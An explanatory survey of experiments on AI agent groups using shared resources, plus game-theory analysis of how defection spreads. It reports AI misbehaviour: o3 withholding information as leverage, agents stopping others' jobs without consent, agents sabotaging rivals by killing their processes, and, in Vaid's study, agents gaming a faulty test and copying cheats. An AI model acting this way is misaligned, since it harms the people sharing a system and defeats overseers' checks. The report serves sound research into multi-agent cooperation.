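An AI agent with a general goal has to decide for itself how much to take, whereas a web crawler follows settings that its operator chose. Since 2024, researchers have tested what groups of these AI agents do with a shared resource.

The best-known early test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they discuss the results. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. A group that catches 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, can keep fishing indefinitely. If each agent takes 11 tons, the lake is empty in the fourth month.

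Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested overfished heavily, and many groups emptied the lake in the first month. No model kept its fish stock alive for the full 12 months in more than 54% of runs. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025, they again found that large models could sustain the stock, while small ones failed unless the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The more recent Avalon-M1 agents kept a fishery stable.

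This evidence suggested that agents overfished because they lacked competence, and that better models would not have this problem. An agent may overfish without being greedy if it can't work out why 11 tons is too much. Later experiments have found that groups of newer agents can fail for other reasons, even when every agent in the group has a selfish reason to do better.

### Hundreds of agents and users who copy success

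Willis and colleagues wanted to study groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every decision would have been slow and expensive, so they had each model describe a strategy in words and then write a program to carry it out. They requested a selfish strategy in half the prompts, using words such as "opportunistic", and a collective one in the other half, using words such as "altruistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs in all.

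The programs played three games of 20 rounds each: the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the common-pool game, and a collective-risk game. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1. After each round, the programs learned how many others had cooperated, but not which ones.

The same instructions produced quite different programs depending on the model. Claude's collective programs contributed 68% of the time and Gemini's only 39%, measured across all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game. But Gemini's selfish programs kept contributions fairly high when they played one another, while GPT's contributed almost nothing. In the common-pool game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and collective ones. In groups of 64, even its collective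 programs achieved only half the attainable welfare.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. The simulation put their agents into random groups, and after four games each user looked at one other user's earnings and decided whether to copy that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same, and 62% if the other user had earned more by half the possible range. A few users also switched at random. The table shows where the population settled after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% at the highest.

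| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, the welfare figure equals the share of choices that were contributions, so 4% means that almost everyone defected. The 23% in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total comes from just missing the target after many have contributed. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini. Its selfish programs also avoided depleting the stock, which explains how welfare could reach 91% when barely half the users asked for collective behaviour.

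### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. When groups form at random, a group of four is much more likely than a group of 64 to contain only collective agents. If such groups earn a lot, other users copy them, even though a collective agent in a mixed group usually earns less than a selfish one.

A simplified public goods game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose some agents are strict conditional cooperators, which contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else does, and the others never contribute. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and n the size of each group.

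Compared with never contributing, a conditional cooperator loses 1 − 2/n in the first round. With probability x^(n−1), all its companions are conditional cooperators too, and it then gains an extra 1 in each of the other 19 rounds. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more on average if

19 · x^(n−1) > 1 − 2/n.

In groups of four, this holds once they make up 30% of the population, but in groups of 64 they have to make up 95%. Each unit contributed also returns less to the contributor in the larger group, 2/64 of a unit instead of half. This explains only a small part of the difference, since the threshold in groups of 64 would still be 89% if each contribution returned half a unit to every member.

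In this example, conditional cooperators can spread without a lucky run of partners, because they earn more on average once they are common enough. Consistent with this, Willis and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they evened out luck by having each user's agent play 16 games before any copying. Stronger copying of high earners changed some of the figures, but larger groups still carried the greater risk.

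Many of the actual programs were more forgiving than the ones in the example. Claude's and GPT's typical collective programs kept contributing when only about a third of the others did. This low threshold makes cooperation easier to start but also easier to exploit.

The experiment leaves out most of the features described in earlier sections that help large groups cooperate. Participants can't recognise or exclude a defector, talk to each other, or choose whom to deal with. The programs react to events in a game but can't revise their rules when these work badly. The simulated users care only about earnings and switch models without effort, whereas real users may stay with a familiar product or dislike an agent that behaves badly towards others. The results are therefore a reasonable forecast for something like the shared online service without safeguards, but a much less reliable guide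 to agents that deal with the same partners every day.

### Agents that all make the same choice

If many agents run on the same model, they may also behave alike without copying each other. Suppose each of 100 agents takes too much in 5% of rounds, and a service can handle 20 greedy agents at once. If the agents decide independently, they will overload the service less than once in ten million rounds. If they all respond to the same cue in the same way, all 100 will be greedy in one round out of 20. Average demand is the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

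Anthropic has found many examples of such conformity. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma are another example.

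This conformity also helps explain how Anthropic's agents flooded their shared job queue. They had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made more than 20,000 requests for every accepted job. It makes sense for one agent to ask frequently, but when all of them do it, the requests fill up the system and none of them gains an advantage.

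*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. Server A had recently recovered from a failure. The official status report still listed it as down, but all the agents saw a record of a successful request there. They had to choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

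If seven agents choose A and two choose B, the servers complete eight jobs. With Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent chose A, so the servers completed about six jobs and B stood idle. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents favoured B, the smaller server, and the servers completed fewer than five jobs.

Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding at A, because any one agent would have done better by moving to B. If the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. But agents with the same information and the same way of reasoning have no basis for deciding which of them should move. The best they can do independently is to choose at random. If each picks A with a probability of 74%, they complete 7.4 jobs on average.

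Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another they saw different ones. Both versions used the same numbers equally often. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
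| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, so the gain came entirely from agents in the same group choosing differently from each other. Haiku's agents still all chose A when told that nine of them were competing. Information that reaches every agent can align their choices, just as the original evidence did.

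Crowding harms results when demand exceeds what the favourite option can handle before the deadline. With only six jobs left, or with a second chance to submit them, Haiku's agents still all chose A, but they finished every job they could have.

Identical agents can also learn to divide their work if they have time and somewhere to talk. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws in total. But they weren't competing for anything scarce, and one agent's discovery didn't hinder another's work.

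### One agent per user or one for everyone

People who share a budget or a calendar could each use their own agent or all share one. Paliskara and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using models as strong as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the researchers with an overnight computing budget, the scenarios involved programmers who wanted their fixes merged before a deadline, patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends placing a joint order or booking. The table shows how close two of the models came to the best possible result when the separate agents could message one another.

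| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging fixes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the joint orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team did.

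Without messages, the teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% of the best result for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. Even with messages, many of Sonnet 5's agents did nothing rather than grab what they could, and the share that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Much of the budget that teams spent went on jobs they never finished.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were more forceful, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. Users whose jobs were stopped would probably not call this cooperation, but it shows that agents that leave other people's jobs alone can also serve a group badly.

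The clinic had a similar problem, because an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment to see an urgent patient in time. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead, and Sonnet 5's offered a waiting list or advice on self-care. Among the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, 80% had an Opus 5 agent that eventually knew all the facts but failed to act on them. Opus 5's agents did better when they could only leave notes in the shared records (81%) than when they could also message each other (70%).

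In the joint orders, agents often missed special requests because they ordered before reading them. Someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had read the request first honoured it much more often. Agents also made unsupported claims about what people wanted in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, although Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that these claims caused the bad orders.

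These comparisons favour the single agent because it sees everyone's requests and has the authority to settle them. Strangers using the same public service would rarely agree to give one agent that much power. The gap therefore measures what a group loses when information and authority are divided, not how selfish its members are. The loss is not inevitable, since with clearer instructions the clinic teams outperformed the single agent.

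### Draining a reserve that could have lasted

It is harder to tell what went wrong in an experiment from *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of the same model each managed a household with solar power and a battery, and shared a larger energy reserve. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day but used 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short each night. They could draw on the reserve, use less or buy from the grid.

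The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled each day, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The researchers changed only this refill rate. When the reserve could replace at least 11 kWh a day, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept it in good condition. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups running at low reasoning effort emptied it within the 24 rounds.

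If each household had used about 0.46 kWh less a night, under 5% of its consumption, total withdrawals would have fallen from 11 kWh to roughly the best refill rate of 9.17 kWh. If all four took their full 2.75 kWh every night, the reserve would be empty in the tenth round. The groups lasted until round 14 to 20 on average, so they must have held back or contributed some of their own surplus, but not enough to keep the reserve from running out. They then had to manage without it, and bought at least 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the game.

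Each agent was instructed to keep its own household supplied for as long as the game lasted. To test whether this goal inevitably drains the reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested households would do. The households would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives considerable weight to later rounds, but would drain it at 0.90, much as the AI agents had.

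The agents therefore acted as if they were impatient, though their instructions were to think of later rounds. They may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or expected the others to drain it anyway. The researchers say their experiment can't tell these explanations apart. More reasoning greatly reduced the damage for Gemini but made no significant difference for the other two models, which suggests the cause may vary between models. The calculation considers only simple policies that never change during the game, so it shows that the agents could have saved the reserve, but not that it was easy to work out how.

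### Withheld help that costs nothing

One way to separate unwillingness to help from inability is to let agents help without giving anything up. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave each of ten agents some pieces of information and two tasks that usually required pieces held by others. Agents could request or send pieces without penalty, and senders kept their own copies. The agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy was to ask for everything needed, answer every request and hand in finished tasks.

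The researchers then used software to automate one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, agents only had to answer them, so a poor result suggested a lack of cooperation. When software answered all the requests, agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so a poor result suggested a lack of competence. The figures are percentages of the tasks that perfect play would complete.

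| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared willingly but was bad at completing its own tasks. OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when software supplied the answers, but it was reluctant to share. In its written reasoning, it treated information as something to trade, noting that one piece "will be a great bargaining chip". About 39% of its private thoughts contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A sharing bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that it had been able to help all along.

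The method works less well for o3-mini. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, yet its results fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. A model that only tended to withhold things should have done about equally badly in both conditions. The many automatic requests may have confused o3-mini. If so, the test counted a failure of competence as a failure of cooperation.

Yadav and colleagues found no relationship between a model's general ability and its results. They tested only eight models, all from 2025, so the finding only weakly suggests that ability doesn't matter. The results are still good evidence that a capable model can cooperate poorly, even when it has nothing to gain and its instructions tell it to help.

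These causes can leave a group with the same poor total, but they need different responses. Changing the payoffs might have helped o3 or the selfish programs in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. It would not help the agents crowding onto server A, because each of them already stood to gain by choosing differently.

### Groups that cooperated

Some recent experiments have found plenty of cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six play a collective-risk game in which each player started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. The group needed 120 units in the pool by the end, so a fair share was 20 per player. If the group fell short, there was a known probability that a disaster would wipe out everyone's remaining units.

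Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. People in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90%, and in none when it was 10%.

However, four of the five models still contributed when there was no risk, although this only reduced their own savings and benefited nobody. When asked separately, three of them also correctly identified which choice would earn more at a given positive risk, but they contributed about the same amount regardless. The agents seem to have habitually paid a fair share, which works well among similar agents but can fail with different partners. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target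 in only 11 of 30 games, whereas all-Gemini groups always reached it.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated users copying successful models, and their result seems to be the opposite of Willis and colleagues'. In a population of six, which made up a single group, copying favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini, which contributed its fair share, when the risk was 50% or 90%.

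The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that played together within a fixed population of 512, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. Within one group, whoever contributes less always keeps more, so a user who looks only at that group will copy the free rider. In a larger population, users can also see that other groups are doing better. Cooperation is therefore most likely when agents interact in small groups and their users compare results widely.

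Newer models may also be better at ending conflicts. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon began sabotaging their rivals' work, for instance by locking them out or killing their processes. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or didn't end.

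### How far the games predict real behaviour

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with today's models are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, and models have probably read about them in training. The models' behaviour may depend more on the wording than on the payoffs, and they may act differently if they notice they are being tested. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals can also look cooperative just because it hasn't noticed that it could cheat.

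Huynh and colleagues' results support the worry that a prompt's wording affects how agents behave. When they removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 units to 35. A different rewording lowered Grok's from 35 to 21. Neither change altered the payoffs. Results can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In October 2026, Ezaki and colleagues ran several batches of GPT-6 Luna agents on one prompt, which left out the record of a successful request. The share of agents that chose server A ranged from 27% to 52% across batches.

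The experiments also provide little basis for estimating how often the strongest current models would overuse a shared resource. Willis and colleagues used small, inexpensive models, as did Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, and every model in the study of withheld help is now well over a year old. Small models may still be a sensible choice for predicting how crowds of agents will behave, since operators who want thousands of agents will look for cheap ones.

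Most of these experiments also fill a group with copies of one model. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions and won't all be Claude. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. The variety on a real service will depend partly on how concentrated the market for models is, which a laboratory game can't determine.

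The experiments are more useful for showing how a failure can happen than for predicting how often it will. If nine agents read the same message and all choose the same server, the other server goes unused, whether or not the agents recognise that they are being tested. Crowding also happens outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that AI companies' crawlers accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline. Those crawlers weren't reasoning about a dilemma, though, so the outcome depended on how their operators had set them up. For deployed agents, too, the operator's instructions may matter more than any general tendency of the model to cooperate.

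The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests measuring properties of agents separately, such as how they weigh the future or whether they keep commitments that leave them worse off, and then using games to test predictions based on those measurements. This would have helped explain why the agents drained the energy reserve. If the same agents had been patient in tasks they did alone, impatience would be an unlikely cause, and their expectations about one another would be a more likely one.

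## How defection spreads, and how fast

A single defection does little harm to a large group unless it leads to others. Participants who see others contributing less may cut their own contributions, and those cheated by a stranger may cheat the next stranger they meet. In both cases, defection spreads to participants who would otherwise have kept cooperating. Agents running on the same model can also fail all at once, without defection spreading from one to another.

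### Contributing a little less than the others

When people play a public goods game for ten rounds without punishment, their contributions nearly always fall, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In an earlier experiment by the economist James Andreoni, contributions recovered when the game restarted, which shouldn't happen if players had simply learned that keeping their tokens pays better. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

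Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, looked for the cause with 140 students in Zurich, who played Fehr and Gächter's game in groups of four with 20 tokens each. In one part, each student filled in a table of how many tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The answers affected real earnings, because the computer chose one member of each group at random and took that person's contribution from their table. In the other part, the students played ten rounds, changing groups every time, and guessed before each round what the others would contribute.

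According to the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. Another 23% were free riders, who never contributed anything. A further 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them again, and the remaining 10% fitted none of these patterns. The average table was close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × the others' average contribution.

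Suppose everyone follows this line and expects the others to repeat what they did last time. Contributions that start at 8 tokens then fall to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. There are no free riders in this example. Everyone is willing to give more when others do, but gives less than the others just gave, so contributions fall from round to round.

The students also started at about 8 tokens, but their contributions fell more slowly and kept falling through all ten rounds, partly because they changed their expectations gradually. When students updated their guesses, they gave a weight of about 57% to the old guess and 42% to what the others had just contributed. Students also contributed somewhat more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds.

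Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the causes of the decline. When simulated players used the students' own tables and updated their expectations as the students had, contributions closely followed the real decline. When they instead contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at about 8. Giving every player the same average table, which removed the free riders, made little difference to the decline. Cooperation in a group can therefore unravel without free riders, as long as most members want to contribute slightly less than their share.

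The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents that follow such a rule. If each agent contributes 5% less than the others did in the last round, contributions halve in about 14 rounds. That takes two weeks at one round a day and 14 seconds at one round a second. It isn't clear that many agents follow such a rule, though. The agents that Huynh and colleagues tested mostly contributed a fair share out of habit, even when it made no sense.

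### Retaliation that passes from partner to partner

Participants who meet a different stranger every time can't punish the one who cheated them. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that they may still be able to sustain cooperation, even if each participant knows only what happened in its own meetings. Each participant applies Grim to the whole community, cooperating until somebody defects in one of its meetings and defecting against everybody from then on.

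The first participant to defect gains g. In the next round, its victim cheats somebody else and the first defector cheats a new partner. Soon four participants are defecting, then eight, and eventually the first defector can't find anyone who still cooperates. Fear of this breakdown deters the first defection, even if nobody would know who started it.

We can work out how fast the breakdown spreads from the share of participants it hasn't reached. A participant escapes for another round only if it was untouched before the round and meets a partner who was untouched too. If pairs form at random, the chance of this is the untouched share multiplied by itself, so the untouched share is squared every round. It begins at 1 − 1/N, with one defector among N participants. After t rounds it is

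(1 − 1/N)^(2^t) ≈ exp(−2^t/N).

While defectors are rare, they almost never meet one another, so their number doubles each round. Camera and Gioffré (2014) note in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that defectors can't multiply faster than this if participants see only their own meetings. The spread slows later because defectors increasingly meet each other, which creates no new defectors.

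| Participants | Rounds to reach half | Rounds to reach 99% | Half reached, one meeting a day | Half reached, one meeting a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 9 days | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 19.4 | 22.1 | 19 days | 19 seconds |
| 1 billion | 29.4 | 32.1 | 29 days | 29 seconds |

A larger population gives little protection, since a thousand times as many participants add only ten rounds. The time between meetings matters much more. If participants meet once a day, an overseer who needs a day to respond could stop the spread after one or two defections, but if they meet every second, the spread would be over long before the overseer responded.

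There is also little warning. In a population of a million, the breakdown reaches about 1,000 participants, or 0.1%, after ten rounds, and 41% nine rounds later.

If participants can see what happens in other meetings, the breakdown spreads faster. Suppose each of 1,000 participants sees what its partner and eight others do in each round. A participant then stays untouched only if it, its partner and those eight others were all untouched before the round. The breakdown reaches half the population in about three rounds.

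### Why the threat needs limits

Faster spread makes the threat stronger. In a population of 1,000, the formula implies that the first defector meets about 9.6 cooperators before cooperation disappears, and in a population of a million about 19.6. Camera and Gioffré show that defecting doesn't pay as long as

(1 + g) × φ ≤ 1,

where φ is the share of the defector's future meetings that will be with cooperators, counting later meetings for less according to the discount factor δ. With g = 0.5, this requires δ to be at least 0.89 among 1,000 participants and about 0.95 among a million. Grim between two players needs only 0.33. If the 1,000 participants can each see eight others, the requirement falls to about 0.71.

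An accidental defection causes the same breakdown. Suppose each of 1,000 participants defects by mistake once in 10,000 rounds. Somebody will make a mistake about every ten rounds, and defection will spread from the first mistake to half the population in about nine rounds. Cooperation that was meant to last indefinitely is mostly gone after 20 rounds, although very few participants have made a mistake.

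The threat may also be hard to believe. A participant who is cheated in the first round knows that almost everybody else is still cooperating, and can slow the breakdown by continuing to cooperate. In the example with 1,000 participants, a victim who cooperates for one more round delays the breakdown by about 0.4 of a round. That delay is worth roughly 0.6 to a very patient victim, who would gain only 0.5 by cheating the next partner. Such a victim would rather keep cooperating, and a potential defector who knows this has less to fear. The threat is believable only when δ lies between about 0.89 and 0.97.

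Kandori avoided the problem by using games where l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough to make victims afraid to cooperate. But Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that l has to become implausibly large as the population grows. According to Camera and Gioffré, an l of N − 2 is always enough in a population of N. For a population of 1,000, that is 998 times the payoff from mutual cooperation.

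*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) offers a better solution, which is to make the punishment milder. After each round, a public random signal determines whether there is an amnesty. If there is, all participants forget past defections and cooperate again. Participants with δ = 0.99 are too patient to carry out the original threat. But if an amnesty follows 5% of rounds, they weigh the consequences of a defection as if δ were 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The threat is then strong enough to deter defection and mild enough for victims to carry out.

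An amnesty also limits the harm from mistakes. With a 5% chance of amnesty each round, a mistake among 1,000 participants destroys about 13 rounds' worth of cooperation on average, instead of all future cooperation. The breakdown often still spreads to the whole group, because there is a 60% chance of no amnesty in the first ten rounds.

Participants without a shared signal can get a similar effect by splitting the rounds into six interleaved games, with rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on forming the first. Each game has an effective discount factor of 0.99^6, again about 0.94. A mistake permanently ends cooperation in one game but doesn't affect the other five.

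Ellison concluded that community retaliation need not be extremely fragile and can be nearly efficient when mistakes are rare. It works less well when some participants always defect. Pei explains that a participant who believes many others always defect may have no reason to cooperate, even after an amnesty.

Frequent mistakes also undermine cooperation. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a large community in which a deal sometimes fails even though both partners did their part. Partners can see each other's past successes and failures, but they can't tell honest failures from dishonest ones. Some retaliation therefore falls on innocent participants, whose next deals then fail as well. The table applies the paper's formula to g = 0.5 and participants who expect to stay a long time.

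| Honest deals that fail | Most that the community can achieve, compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 12% | 0% |

Cooperation ends abruptly as honest failures become more common. It is still worth having at a failure rate of 10%, but is impossible by 12%. If g is above 1, it is impossible at any failure rate. The formula excludes arrangements in which two partners defect even though both would prefer to cooperate, so a community that could hold its members to such arrangements might do better. Pairs who always deal with each other suffer less from noise, because a failure in one partnership doesn't affect any other.

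### How people behave with changing partners

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested this kind of retaliation with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Most played in groups of 14. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, and both g and l were 1. Some students kept the same partner for a whole game, while others met a random member of the group each round. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that fear of a breakdown could sustain full cooperation even with random partners. After each round, they also displayed a random number that players could have used to coordinate an amnesty.

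Cooperation started at similar levels with fixed and random partners. It rose as players with fixed partners gained experience, but dropped towards zero with random partners. Telling players what their new partner had done in the previous round, or what the partner's last pair had earned, made little difference. Reducing the group to six also made little difference.

In some sessions, the students also said how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Between half and four fifths of each group named a number, typically eight. Almost all the rest said they would never cooperate.

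These answers suggest how a few defectors can end cooperation in a group. Suppose every conditional cooperator in a group of 14 needs to see eight others cooperating. Cooperation can survive five members who never cooperate, because the other nine each still see eight others cooperating. With a sixth, the remaining eight each see only seven, and they all stop. In the actual sessions, between three and seven of the 14 said they would never cooperate.

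Many of the students began by cooperating and gave up after meeting defectors, apparently out of disappointment, but the prospect of a breakdown didn't deter others from defecting. Duffy and Xie's experiment had a different result because the players knew that its computer programs were certain to retaliate. Community retaliation can apparently deter people who are sure that it will happen, but strangers don't seem to adopt it on their own.

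The collapse was also reversible. Whenever a new game began, a few players tried cooperating again, though fewer did so as the session went on. Cooperation recovered easily when the experimenters switched a group from random to fixed partners, and collapsed at once when they switched a group from fixed to random. The players were still willing to cooperate, but they couldn't sustain it with random partners.

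### AI agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how bad conduct spreads among AI agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. Agents were told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and not to write code that treated the test's inputs as a special case. Agents cheated by writing such code to pass the faulty test.

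In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. The table combines results from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
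| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Rejecting a cheat helped, but its code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

Even without a bad example to follow, 33% of agents in new teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

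Other models also copied cheats. Only 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, but 86% did once it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Claude's result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

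These experiments measure the spread of rule-breaking rather than free riding on a shared good. An agent that cheated took nothing from its teammates, so the others weren't retaliating or protecting themselves. They may have taken the accepted cheat as permission. One agent reasoned that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". They could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. Both explanations probably apply, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, yet many copied it even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent can take too much from a shared service without being shown how, so copying may matter less there.

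### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid made one agent cheat in every round and 64 others submit honest code. The remaining 191 were free to choose.

On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

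Most of the initial 11% can't have been copying the planted cheater. It had six neighbours, so at most six of the 191 free agents, or 3%, could have copied it in the first round. A further experiment suggests that honest failures made the agents look for another way to pass. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed, while none cheated when the record was empty.

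The second problem was given to 3,055 agents, a third of those in the network experiment. None of them cheated, though every network contained a planted cheater. A cheat that spreads widely on one task can therefore fail to spread on another. If the 44% and 2% cover both problems, they probably exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because agents on the more tempting problem were more likely both to cheat by themselves and to have cheating neighbours.

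Warnings slowed the spread. When the planted honest agents told the others that the test was faulty, the cheating rate on the first problem after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, where agents could see one cheater's unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The timing mattered, since 20% of warned agents copied an unlabelled cheat but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Agents also had to see the warning in the team chat. A note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code had almost no effect.

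### Why many collapses are slower or incomplete

Cheating in these networks spread much more slowly than it would have if every agent had copied its cheating neighbors. In that case, assuming random links, cheating would have risen from 11% to about half the free agents in the next round and more than 95% in the round after that. The real networks took three rounds to reach 30%.

The retaliation formula also assumes that every victim starts defecting. The next table shows how many rounds defection takes to reach half the population if meeting a defector converts a cooperator only some of the time.

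| Chance of conversion | 1,000 participants | 1 million participants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 16 | 33 |
| 10% | 72 | 144 |

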